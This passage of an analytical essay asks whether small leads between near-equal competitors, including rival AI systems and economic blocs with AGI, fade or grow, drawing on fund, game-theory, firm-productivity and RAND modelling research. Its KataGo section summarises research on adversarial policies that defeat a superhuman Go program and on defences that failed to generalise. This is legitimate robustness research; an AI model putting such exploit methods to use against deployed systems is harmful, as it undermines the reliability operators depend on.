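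Other figures in the same scorecard complicate this conclusion. Of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for both of the next two years, about twice the 25% expected by chance. Of the funds in the bottom quarter over 2020–22, 49% were in the top quarter over 2023–25, compared with 6% of those that started in the top quarter. Independent luck would not produce such a reversal. A likelier cause is that funds holding similar shares rise and fall together, so one market swing can reverse the whole ranking. If so, several hundred funds over five years provide only a handful of independent trials, too few to show whether the managers differ in skill.

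Persistence also varies between markets. Among funds that buy high-yield bonds, which are loans to riskier companies, 47% of the top quarter in 2016–20 were in the top quarter again in 2021–25. That first top quarter contained only 38 funds, so about 18 repeated, compared with the nine or ten expected by chance.

Even a fund with an excellent long record has usually performed poorly for a few years, and an investor who judged it on those years alone would have rejected it. Among funds in the top quarter over ten years, 92% had spent at least one three-year stretch in the bottom half, according to Fiducient Advisors' *An Update to our Analysis of Performance, Consistency and Persistence*.

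The spread of returns has narrowed, as the paradox predicts. CFA Institute's article reports that since 2003 the returns of large-company funds have tended to stay closer to the index they try to beat. However, its author suspects this is partly because managers have begun to imitate the index, which gives them all much the same results whether they are able or not. Opportunities to stand out may also vary from year to year. Mauboussin and Callahan point out that even a skilled manager can't stand out when most shares move together.

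There is better evidence that fund managers have some skill on average. *Who Is On the Other Side?* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) finds that US share funds beat their benchmarks by an average of 0.67 percentage points a year between 1976 and 2024, after adjusting for risk but before fees. The fees were about as large as the gain, so investors kept almost none of it. According to Morningstar, only 25% of actively managed funds survived and beat their passive rivals over the ten years to June 2026.

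Similar returns can also conceal large differences in ability. In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2013) measure skill by the money a fund extracts from the market, and find large differences that last for as long as ten years. Investors recognise the better managers and give them more money, which makes a high percentage return harder to earn. Suppose one manager runs a $1 billion fund and finds bargains worth $10 million a year, while another runs a $100 million fund and finds $1 million a year. Both beat the market by 1%, so their returns look equal, but the first is ten times as productive and collects ten times the fees if both charge the same rate.

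Competition may also hide improvement across the whole industry. *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, a University of Chicago working paper, finds that funds became more skilled over time without performing better, because the industry was growing and funds were competing for the same opportunities with more money.

### What this means for rival AI systems

When two AI systems are nearly equal in skill, the better one is more likely to finish ahead the more independent tasks they attempt. Suppose one coding system completes 80.5% of its tasks and its rival completes 80%. The better system has only slightly more than an even chance of being ahead after 100 tasks, but a chance of over 99% after 100,000. Popular AI systems handle far more tasks than that, so customers as a group could notice differences too small for any one customer to see.

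The tasks may be far from independent, though. Copies of one model tend to have the same weaknesses, so a change in the kind of work customers want could make thousands of copies succeed or fail together. Even a very large number of tasks might then leave it unclear which system is better.

If a single contest decides the outcome, such as a short war or a race to file one patent, a small lead gives the better side only slightly more than an even chance. This weakens the case for sacrificing a lot to get slightly ahead. But the contest still has a winner, who gains just as much if the win was due to luck. The two sides may also want different numbers of contests. Mauboussin advises the stronger competitor to simplify the game and the weaker one to complicate it, since unusual tactics and unpredictable conditions make an upset more likely.

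Repetition has a very different effect when one loss is final. A defender that stops 99% of attacks, and cannot recover from one that gets through, has a 37% chance of surviving 100 independent attacks (0.99¹⁰⁰). Stopping 99.5% raises that chance to 61%, so a half-percentage-point difference in skill matters a great deal. Over 1,000 attacks, both defenders have less than a 1% chance of surviving.

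## Can a superhuman player still be beaten by a weaker one?

The last section treated skill as a single number, so the better side had an edge over everyone below it. That assumption fails when results are non-transitive, meaning that A usually beats B and B usually beats C, but C usually beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest case, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

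Elo ratings can't represent such a cycle. Suppose three programs play one another, and each scores 70% against one rival and 30% against the other. All three average 50%, so they get the same rating, which predicts an even match between any two of them. But one program scores 70% in every match, the result Elo would predict for a rating gap of 147 points.

### Average strength and exploitability

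Average results are also a poor guide to how badly a player could lose to somebody who had studied their play. Exploitability measures this. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on poker programs, defines it as the extra payoff an opponent can get from the best possible counter to a strategy, compared with the payoff if both sides played perfectly.

In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, a player who always picks rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always picks paper wins every game. A player who picks rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each has an exploitability of 0.1, because an opponent who always picks paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%. A player who picks all three at random and equally often has an exploitability of zero. Yet in a tournament against opponents who pick this way, all three players would break even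 on average.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy with zero exploitability is an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees at least the game value on average against any opponent. In a game as large as Go, nobody can compute the best counter to a given program, so researchers train an opponent against it. Whatever that opponent wins is a lower bound on the program's exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might win more.

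### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that cycles are not common among the best players. If they were, equal ratings would be little help in predicting any particular match. The paper's hypothesis covers the games that people enjoy, which reward practice but also allow many styles of play. If all the strategies in such a game are stacked by strength, and the width at each height shows how many cycles there are, the shape should resemble a spinning top. It is wide at middling skill, where one style can counter another, and narrow near the top, where the outcome depends mostly on skill. It also narrows at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everybody.

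A proof shows that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Two players could use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose according to a table fixed in advance. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle. Each player can place stones on half the board without interference, which leaves room for about 1,000 bits of code, enough to identify that many strategies. Nobody trying to win would play any of them, so they belong in the wide middle of the top and are not evidence about its tip.

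The team tested the shape on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, StarCraft II and Go on a 3×3 board. For most of them, they generated about 1,000 agents per game by varying a search program's depth and random seed, and added some agents that tried to lose. They had the agents play one another and used the results to sort them into clusters. The first cluster contains the agents in the mixture that no other agent can beat on average. The researchers then removed those agents, found the best mixture among the rest, and repeated the process. An agent that beats all the others forms a cluster alone, while three agents that relate like rock, paper and scissors form a cluster of three. The clusters were largest among agents of middling strength and shrank towards both the weakest and the strongest, though in 3×3 Go even the top cluster had more than one agent.

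Two later studies looked for the same shape in games between people. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used more than a billion games from two online chess sites. They grouped players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one player, and counted the clusters and the three-way cycles. Cycles were most common between ratings of about 1300 and 1700, where most of the players were. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, found cycles at mid-range ratings in over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

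The chess study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It averages thousands of people into one rating band, which hides cycles between individuals, and those are the cycles that matter to a player preparing for a particular rival. Where the researchers had no games between two bands, they filled in the score that the ratings predict, and such predictions can never form a cycle. Games are scarcest at extreme ratings, so this method may account for some of the narrowing there.

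If the hypothesis is right, it supports step 3 of the argument from chess, that rivals' results become equal near the ceiling. Two players near the ceiling would have few stylistic weaknesses for each other to exploit, so equal ratings would mean equal results.

But some games do not have this shape. In Blotto, two commanders each divide a fixed force among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each field. With nine units and three fields, a division of 5–4–0 loses to 0–5–4, which loses to 4–0–5, which loses to 5–4–0. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the clusters in Blotto kept growing as play improved, because better players have to mix more and more strategies. They regard Blotto as a game made for theorists, but much of what companies and armies do is divide a limited budget among several fronts, so the narrow top may be a feature of games people play for fun.

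### A program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat it. An ordinary Go program learns by playing itself, but their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could feed positions to that network and see its output, but had no access to its internal workings. They first trained the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

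The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team blocked this trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a second attacker. This one exploits a more serious weakness: it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

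Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

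The attacker is a poor Go player that loses even to amateurs. Its 97% score against KataGo would normally imply a rating about 600 points higher than KataGo's, but here an amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. People can learn the attacker's strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

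Wang and colleagues present this as a challenge to the spinning top hypothesis. In its idealised form, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. An amateur, the attacker and KataGo form a cycle, so all three would have to share a layer that stretches from club level to far above the best professionals. Czarnecki and colleagues would probably have missed such a cycle. Except in StarCraft, where the agents came from training DeepMind's program AlphaStar, they sampled general players, none built to defeat one particular opponent.

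The hypothesis can still be true if KataGo, despite its strength, is far from the tip. But then it gives little support to step 3, because a system could be far better than every human without being near the region where cycles disappear.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, had the program begin a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits against a network from May 2023.

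In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) then tested three defences more thoroughly, training new attackers against each. The first was Wu's method, which by then had run for much longer. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

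| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (different attacker) | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds (different attacker) | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds (same attacker as in the row above) | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

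The attacker with the 91% win rate used a new trick. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. All the other wins in the table came from variations on the ring. These variations look much alike to a human and are equally easy to deal with, but KataGo still misjudged new ones after training on many such rings.

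During the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games. But these defences did not generalise to the next attack, and the final attacker needed only 26% as much computing power as the defended network.

### Why self-play can leave such gaps

Wu had suggested that KataGo's type of network judges whether a group of stones is safe by a local method that breaks down on large groups. The transformer should not have had that problem, yet it lost to the same kind of attack. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. The training method is therefore the more likely cause of the weakness.

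In self-play both sides have the same blind spots. If neither side detects that a ring is in danger, neither tries to capture it, and the games contain no example for the program to learn from. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing a single opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration in this way. Some idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium, but programs that learn from a limited number of games against recent copies of themselves have no such guarantee.

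A simulation by Czarnecki and colleagues supports the idea that variety among opponents matters. They kept a population of agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the current members on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but above a critical size, the population reached the strongest agents in almost all the experiments with real games. When Sanjaya and colleagues ran the same simulation on their table of human chess results, a population of 50 was enough.

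The Xiangqi study applied this remedy to a full-sized game. Li and colleagues trained their program JiangJun against a mixture of past opponents, and trained an AlphaZero-style program for comparison. They then trained a specialised opponent against each. These opponents won 25.5% of their games against the AlphaZero-style program but only 8.4% against JiangJun. In this case, the program that was harder to exploit was also the stronger player.

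### Does perfect play make this irrelevant?

One reply to the Go experiments is that they show only what happens below perfect play, since a perfect player by definition cannot be exploited. More search and training did make KataGo harder to beat. It lost less often to the 2022 attacker as it searched more, and an attacker trained against the nine-round version for 1,401 days of processor time still won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with much more training of this kind, KataGo would take too much computation to exploit.

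Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as the same paper acknowledges. A chess engine can make a small mistake and still draw, whereas losing a single point can decide a close game of Go.

How reassuring this is depends on how close real systems come to perfect play. Researchers can compute almost perfect play in very small games. Leduc poker, which uses six cards, has 936 distinct decision points, and the computation in *StratFormer* brought exploitability below one millionth. Go is far larger, with about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and perfect play is not settled even on a 9×9 board, which is less than a quarter of the full size. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), a forum post about a large collection of analysed openings, reports that most of the lines considered drawn stayed drawn after much more computation, but that the evaluations of some other variations changed a lot.

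KataGo's lead over the best humans is also smaller than many people assumed. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, apparently without using any such trick.

Zero exploitability means that no allowed move can hurt you, and one can establish this only if the list of moves is fixed. In an open-ended domain the list can grow, so a company or army that is safe against everything its rivals can do today may be vulnerable to something they invent next year.

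### What poker players gain from knowing their opponent

KataGo's attackers exploited one catastrophic mistake. Errors in poker are more ordinary and smaller, and a player has to choose between playing safely and making the most of an opponent's weaknesses. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average against anyone, but doesn't look for the opponent's mistakes.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) tests equilibrium play in Leduc poker against a set of weak opponents written to have fixed habits. For each opponent, it compares the chips per hand that equilibrium play wins with what the best possible counter-strategy would win.

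| Opponent's habit | Equilibrium play | Best counter-strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.66 | 2.38 |
| Nearly always raises | 0.37 | 2.37 |
| Always calls | 0.64 | 1.47 |
| Nearly always folds | 0.58 | 1.09 |
| Plays very cautiously | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The contrast is sharper in Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards. Equilibrium play exactly broke even against two of the opponents, one far too aggressive and one far too cautious, which is the same result it would get against a perfect player. A player who knew their habits could have won a quarter of a chip per hand from either.

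AlphaExploitem, the program that gives the paper its name, tries to win some of this money. It keeps a record of earlier hands against the same opponent and adjusts its play accordingly. Against the eight weak Leduc opponents from its training, it won an average of 1.10 chips per hand. Equilibrium play won 0.41, and the best counter-strategies would have averaged 1.53. When the researchers hid the record from the program, its winnings fell to 0.54. Its general skill at the game was unchanged, so about half of its winnings came from information about the particular opponent. Against 12 opponents it had never met, it won 1.16 chips per hand with the record and 0.52 without it.

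These opponents were crude, though, and almost none ever changed their habits. A player can gain very little against an opponent that plays close to equilibrium. One such opponent in Kuhn poker would have lost only a thousandth of a chip per hand to the best counter-strategy. So knowing each other's habits is worth almost nothing to rivals who are near the ceiling, as the argument from chess requires.

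Exploiting an opponent is also risky, because a player who departs from equilibrium becomes exploitable too. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, constant paper wins 0.1 points per game from the player who favours rock, but loses a full point whenever that player anticipates it and chooses scissors. Constant paper comes out ahead only if this happens less than about once in 11 games. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) reviews ways to limit the danger. In one, a program computes the best strategy against an assumed opponent who follows the observed habits with some fixed probability and otherwise plays to beat the program. The lower that probability, the closer the program stays to equilibrium.

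### How long does knowledge of a rival stay useful?

Two AI systems with equal scores on every public test can therefore get very unequal results against each other if one has found a weakness in the other. This advantage doesn't appear in any ranking, and a competitor that is weaker overall may hold it.

An exploit may not work for long, however. KataGo's attackers played against a program that wasn't being updated, and a modest amount of training was enough to stop any attack its developer had seen. An exploit is most valuable if its owner can keep it secret and use it once in a decisive contest, such as a war fought before the other side has developed countermeasures. In a long series of contests, each use gives the rival an example to learn from, and whoever finds new weaknesses faster keeps the advantage.

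Access to the stronger program also helps an attacker. Wang and colleagues could run as many games as they liked against KataGo because anyone can download it. Without further training, the same attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Secrecy is only a partial defence, because people who understood the idea behind the attack later beat several other top programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

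## What happens to a lead when each gain helps to win the next?

Chess has almost no carry-over, because every game starts level. In a match where the loser of each game gave up a pawn for the rest of the match, two equal engines might draw the first 40 games as usual. But once one of them won, it would start the next game a pawn ahead, which is enough to win about half the time and almost never lose. It would soon be two pawns ahead, then three. A single win in game 41 would decide the match, even though the engines were still equal in ability and as close to perfect play as before.

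Most competition outside games has some carry-over of this kind. A company can carry over money to spend on research or lower prices, knowledge such as what it learned from building its last aircraft model, or a position such as having many customers whose files open only in its software. Rivals erode these advantages at different speeds. They can hire away engineers or take a product apart to see how it works, but they have to win over customers one at a time.

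### A simple model of a lead

An invented example shows how carry-over and catching up work against each other. Let *G* be the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, measured in sales, say, or in computing power. When *G* is 0.1, the leader is 10.5% ahead. Suppose the leader would grow faster than the follower by *g* a year if neither could copy the other, and that the follower removes a share *c* of the gap each year by copying, learning or buying. Then:

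change in *G* per year = *g* − *cG*

The gap stops changing when the two terms are equal, at *G* = *g*/*c*. If the leader grows 1% a year faster and the catch-up rate is 10%, *G* settles at 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, so the leader stays about 10.5% ahead. If the catch-up rate is zero, the same difference in growth puts the leader 10.5% ahead after ten years and at 2.7 times the follower's level after a hundred, and the gap keeps growing.

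In this version, the effect of a head start fades. A leader that begins twice as large as the follower is 37% ahead after ten years and 14% ahead after thirty, and its lead keeps shrinking toward the same 10.5%. This fits step 4 of the argument from chess, that an early lead loses its value. The two sides still don't become equal unless their growth rates become equal.

Now suppose that being ahead makes the leader grow faster, because it has more money to invest or more customers to learn from. If a gap of *G* adds *fG* to the leader's yearly growth, then:

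change in *G* per year = *g* + (*f* − *c*)*G*

With *g* at 1% and *c* at 10%, as before, the outcome depends on *f*:

| Feedback (*f*) | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | The leader settles 10.5% ahead |
| 5% | The leader settles 22% ahead |
| 9% | The leader settles at 2.7 times the follower's size |
| 10% | *G* grows by 0.01 a year without limit |
| 20% | *G* grows without limit, eventually doubling about every seven years |

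If the two sides have the same underlying growth rate (*g* = 0), any lead closes when *f* is smaller than *c* and widens when *f* is larger.

A lead can widen very slowly. With *f* at 12% and *c* at 10%, a lead of 10% takes 35 years to reach 21%. With *f* at 30% and *c* unchanged, it takes three and a half years. When *f* and *c* are nearly equal, small changes in either greatly affect the outcome, as the second and third rows of the table show. Observers who know both rates only roughly may therefore be unable to tell whether a lead will fade or grow.

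### How prizes magnify a small gap

The strength of the feedback depends partly on how much more the leader wins for being slightly better. Economists often describe this with a formula named after Gordon Tullock. If one side brings *x* to a contest and the other brings *y*, the first side's chance of winning is:

*x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*)

The exponent *r* measures how decisive a small advantage is. At *r* = 1, the contest works like a raffle, so a side with 11 tickets against 10 wins 52% of the time. With the same 10% advantage, a side wins 72% of the time at *r* = 10 and 99% at *r* = 50. A 10% advantage equals about 17 Elo points at *r* = 1 and 166 at *r* = 10.

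The formula can also describe how two sellers divide a market. A slightly better restaurant gets only slightly more customers, because its tables fill up and some people live closer to its rival. But a slightly better search engine may get nearly all the users, since it can serve everyone at once and switching is free.

Suppose two companies that are equally good at everything split a yearly prize by Tullock's formula and reinvest what they get. A company that took the whole prize would grow four percentage points a year faster than one that took nothing, and the follower's catch-up removes 10% of *G* each year. For small gaps, the feedback *f* is 4% × *r*/2. At *r* = 1 it is 2%, far below the catch-up rate, so a lead fades. At *r* = 10 it is 20%, so even a 1% lead grows, doubling about every seven years at first.

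The lead in this example eventually stops growing because nobody can take more than the whole prize. At *r* = 10, the leader settles 47% ahead in resources, which is enough to win 98% of the prize every year. So a limit on the lead doesn't make the results equal, and whichever company was ahead at the start, perhaps by luck, keeps winning almost all of the prize.

### RAND's model of two blocs

Sytsma's report for RAND applies equations of the same form to two economic blocs that both have artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work a human can). Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state in which each gain helps the leader win the next, so that the follower cannot restore the balance soon enough to matter.

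The model tracks gaps in technology quality, deployment and hardware. Technology quality is how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI. Deployment is how widely a bloc has put AI to work. Hardware is the stock of chips, data centres and power that the AI runs on. Sytsma had little data for many of the rates, so the simulations draw them at random from wide ranges.

| Gap | What widens it | Strength per year | The gap's own tendency, per year |
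|---|---|---|---|
| Technology quality | Lessons learned from AI in use | 0 to 1 | From shrinking by 30% to growing by 50% |
| Deployment | Better technology, which makes AI worth using more widely | 0 to 1 | Shrinks by 9% to 36%, and faster if hardware is short |
| Hardware | Higher income, part of which goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Shrinks by 10% to 37% |

A lead can keep growing in three ways. One is through a technology gap that widens by itself, as it might if AI sped up AI research. The blocs then diverge whatever the other rates are.

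The second route, the development flywheel, can work even when technology leaks to the follower. Better technology leads to wider use, and the leader learns from wider use how to improve the technology. When hardware is plentiful, the blocs diverge if the product of these two feedbacks exceeds the product of the two catch-up rates. Suppose catch-up shrinks the technology gap by 14% a year, which halves it in about five years, and the deployment gap by 20% a year. The product of these rates is 0.028. If both feedbacks are 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and the blocs converge. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the leader pulls away.

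The third route starts when hardware is scarce. The shortage slows the leader at first, but the leader has a higher income and can buy more hardware. It can then deploy more AI, learn more from it and earn still more. The shortage then protects the lead, because the poorer bloc can't afford the hardware it lacks.

Only about 20% of the simulation runs converged, but this doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that one bloc pulls away, because the result depends on the range assumed for the technology gap's tendency to grow or shrink by itself. That range is −0.30 to +0.50, with every value equally likely. The gap therefore grows by itself in five runs out of eight, and all of those diverge, so at most 37.5% of runs could have converged. Sytsma derives the upper end of the range from scenarios of automated AI research, and says that the two feedbacks in the flywheel have no empirical precedent.

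Sytsma counts a run as divergent if the gap tends to grow, however slowly. In the divergent runs that didn't reach a hundredfold gap in income, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Between 39% and 62% of all runs reached a hundredfold gap, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responds. A gap that large would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades. In 96% of these extreme runs, the technology gap was growing by itself. Nearly all the others came from reinvestment in hardware, and only two runs out of more than 2,000 came from the flywheel alone.

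A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to 24 raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%. In a model with fixed rates, whether a lead grows depends on those rates, and the size of the lead affects how soon it matters.

### What if both blocs reach the same ceiling?

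Sytsma doesn't discuss a ceiling on technology, but its effect can be worked out from the equations. If both blocs reached the same limit, the technology gap would be zero and would stay there. All three routes to divergence pass through that gap, so none of them would work. The deployment gap would shrink. Income would still feed back into the hardware gap, but by at most 0.1 a year, and the gap shrinks by at least about that much in every run. With shrinkage of 20% a year and feedback of 0.05, the hardware gap would halve in about four and a half years.

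This supports the argument from chess, provided that steps 1 and 2 are right and a common ceiling exists within reach. In a shorter article on the report, Sytsma uses the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek as an example to argue that a follower that closes the capability gap through greater efficiency has not closed the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. The model qualifies this point, because in it those gaps can last for years but can't keep growing unless the technology gap reopens.

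However, this result depends on the model's simplifications. The model omits customer lock-in and a Tullock-style prize that goes mostly to whoever is slightly ahead. Both could let a lead in deployment sustain itself after the technology has become equal. The leader in the model also doesn't use its wealth to obstruct the follower.

Other assumptions push the results towards divergence. The model holds all rates constant over the 20 years, however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when there was more to copy, some leads that grow without limit in the model would settle at a very large but finite size. The two blocs don't trade in goods, and the model leaves out alliances and political responses. It also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that the systems do what their operators intend. An appendix relaxes the labour assumption and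 finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, though the timing may change.

The simulations do include one way for the follower to respond. Once the leader is five times as rich, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which weakens several of the feedbacks at once. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the strongest form of this policy prevented it in 93% of those where technology did not reinforce itself, but in only 12% of those where it did. A follower deciding whether it can safely wait therefore needs to know why the leader is pulling ahead, as well as by how much.

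### Do firms in the same industry become equal?

Firms are a partial test of these models because they can reinvest their gains and copy one another. If copying were fast and complete, firms that make the same product should be about equally productive.

Factories in the same industry are not equally productive. Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) ranks factories within narrow US manufacturing industries by how much they produce from the same labour, capital and materials. These industries are as narrow as saw-blade manufacturing, an example from Syverson's *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (2012). On average, the factory at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the one at the 10th. In China and India, the ratio is more than five to one.

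A producer's lead or lag in productivity fades fairly quickly. Studies that Syverson reviews estimate that 60% to 80% of a difference carries over from one year to the next. At that rate, a factory that was 92% more productive than another would be between 5% and 24% ahead after five years. The true fading could be slower, though, because some of the apparent fading may be measurement error and part of an advantage may be permanent.

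The wide spread can persist only if new differences keep replacing the old ones. If productivity follows a bell curve, random changes of 15% to 20% a year, up or down, would be enough to maintain the spread Syverson found. So an industry can keep a large gap between its best and worst producers for decades even though the producers at the top keep changing. In chess, by contrast, new discoveries have become too small to upset the balance between the best players.

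The gap between the best firms and the others also widened during the 2000s. *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) used company accounts from 24 countries and defined the frontier as the most productive 5% of firms in each industry and year. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker at the frontier grew by about 2.8% a year in manufacturing and 3.6% in services, compared with 0.6% and 0.4% among all other firms. By 2013, the ratio of frontier firms' output per worker to that of other firms had risen by about 30% in manufacturing and 47% in services.

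Andrews and colleagues still found most of the divergence after correcting for mark-ups. The correction matters because the study measures output by its value, so higher prices could produce the same pattern. Frontier firms' growing power to charge more explained less than a third of the divergence in services and little of it in manufacturing.

The gap widened partly because lagging firms caught up more slowly. A firm further behind the frontier tends to improve faster, but this effect weakened by almost 30% between the late 1990s and the years after 2010. In the simple model above, a 30% lower catch-up rate would increase a leader's advantage from 10.5% to about 15% with no change in its underlying growth. Government policy seems to affect the catch-up rate. The gap grew more in service industries that governments did less to open to competition, and Andrews and colleagues attribute about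 40% of the divergence in those industries to slow reform.

### Are the leaders pulling away from each other?

Comparing the top 5% of firms with the rest gives little information about near-peers, which are the subject of the argument from chess. Two leading firms could stay level with each other while both pull further ahead of the average firm.

Andrews and colleagues therefore also compared firms within the frontier. In information services, which include web portals and data hosting, the top 2% of firms pulled away from the firms just below them by 3.4% a year in output per worker, or 2.2% a year after accounting for capital. They found no such pattern in other services. One would expect this from Tullock's formula, because an information service can copy its product at almost no cost and often becomes more useful as more people join, so a slightly better firm can serve the whole market.

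David Autor and colleagues studied "superstar firms", highly productive companies that take a growing share of their industry's sales. Andrews and colleagues cite the Autor team's finding that sales became more concentrated in industries where firms were slower to cite each other's patents, a sign that knowledge was spreading slowly. This suggests a low catch-up rate and a decisive market tend to occur together, but it doesn't show which causes the other, since a dominant firm may also hold back the spread of knowledge.

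New technologies now reach new countries sooner than they used to but spread to a smaller share of the firms there, according to research that Andrews and colleagues discuss. A country can therefore have a few companies close to the world's best while most of its economy falls further behind. Two countries competing in AI could have equally good laboratories and still get different economic benefits from them.

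### How long does one firm's lead last?

Membership of the leading group kept changing even as its gap over other firms grew. In services, ranking firms by how efficiently they used both labour and capital, 48% of frontier firms in 2001–03 had been at the frontier a year earlier, rising to 55% in 2011–13. Leading firms were becoming more entrenched, but close to half of the group was still new each year. About half of the newcomers in 2011–13 had been in the top fifth of firms a year earlier. Some of this turnover would be random, because a firm near the boundary can cross it without any lasting change.

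Research on profits gives conflicting answers. In *Sustained competitive advantage*, Wiggins and Ruefli (2002) followed 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years. Only a very small minority did clearly better than their rivals, and they very rarely did so for long. Their *Schumpeter's ghost* adds that advantages became significantly harder to sustain over time.

Wibbens, in *Performance persistence in the presence of higher-order resources*, estimates that a competitive advantage lasts about 18 years on average. According to INSEAD's *Why some companies are more profitable for years longer than their competitors* (2018), researchers had previously put the average at about five years, and Wibbens's data covered 4,000 US firms over three decades. If advantages end at a constant rate, 14% of them last more than ten years when the average is five years, and 57% do when the average is 18.

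Wibbens explains the longer figure as a form of carry-over. A patent or a popular brand produces profit directly, and rivals eventually get around it. Good planning, accurate forecasts and skill at buying other companies produce no profit by themselves, but they help a firm obtain the next patent or brand before the current one loses its value. A rival can copy the firm's current product without gaining these abilities.

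The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. Profits vary a good deal from year to year, so a firm with a lasting advantage can have several ordinary years. A study that requires clearly superior results will miss such firms. A model that estimates underlying advantage can include them, but its estimate depends on the model being right. Baaij, De Jong and Van Dalen (2008) reviewed this literature and describe the evidence as mixed, but report that most studies published between 1974 and 2003 found that superior performance persists.

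The trend is in dispute too. Wiggins and Ruefli studied profits and found that leads were getting shorter, whereas Andrews and colleagues studied productivity and found that firms were becoming more likely to stay at the frontier. Both findings can be true, because the measures differ and Wiggins and Ruefli wrote before most of the years that Andrews and colleagues cover. The later data end in 2014, before the AI boom, so they can't show whether AI has lengthened or shortened firms' leads.

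As more recent evidence of how much companies are investing in AI hardware, Sytsma cites worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure of about $103 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly $410 billion a year. That is about 0.4% of the world's output, near the bottom of the RAND model's range for reinvestment, which goes up to 10%. If that share rises, a leader's income will buy it a larger advantage in hardware, and the feedback will strengthen.

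A temporary lead can be worth a lot. Suppose a lead brings in an extra $100 million a year until it ends, and the leader discounts future income by 10% a year. The lead is worth about $330 million today if it lasts five years on average, and about $640 million if it lasts 18. Even the shorter lead could justify spending heavily to get ahead, and the leader can use the income to pursue the next lead before rivals have caught up.

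## Do open-ended activities have an upper limit on performance?

In the RAND model, a lead in technology cannot keep growing once both blocs reach the same upper limit. But progress in an activity can level off for three reasons, only two of which are upper limits.

Performance can seem to reach a limit because the score has a maximum, as an exam does at 100%. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, points out that in some tasks the last fraction of a percent matters most. An autopilot that is right 99.9% of the time makes a tenth as many errors as one that is right 99% of the time, but its score is less than one point higher.

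Another reason is uncertainty that no ability removes. Suppose an event has a true probability *p*, and a forecaster says *q*. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average it will be:

expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

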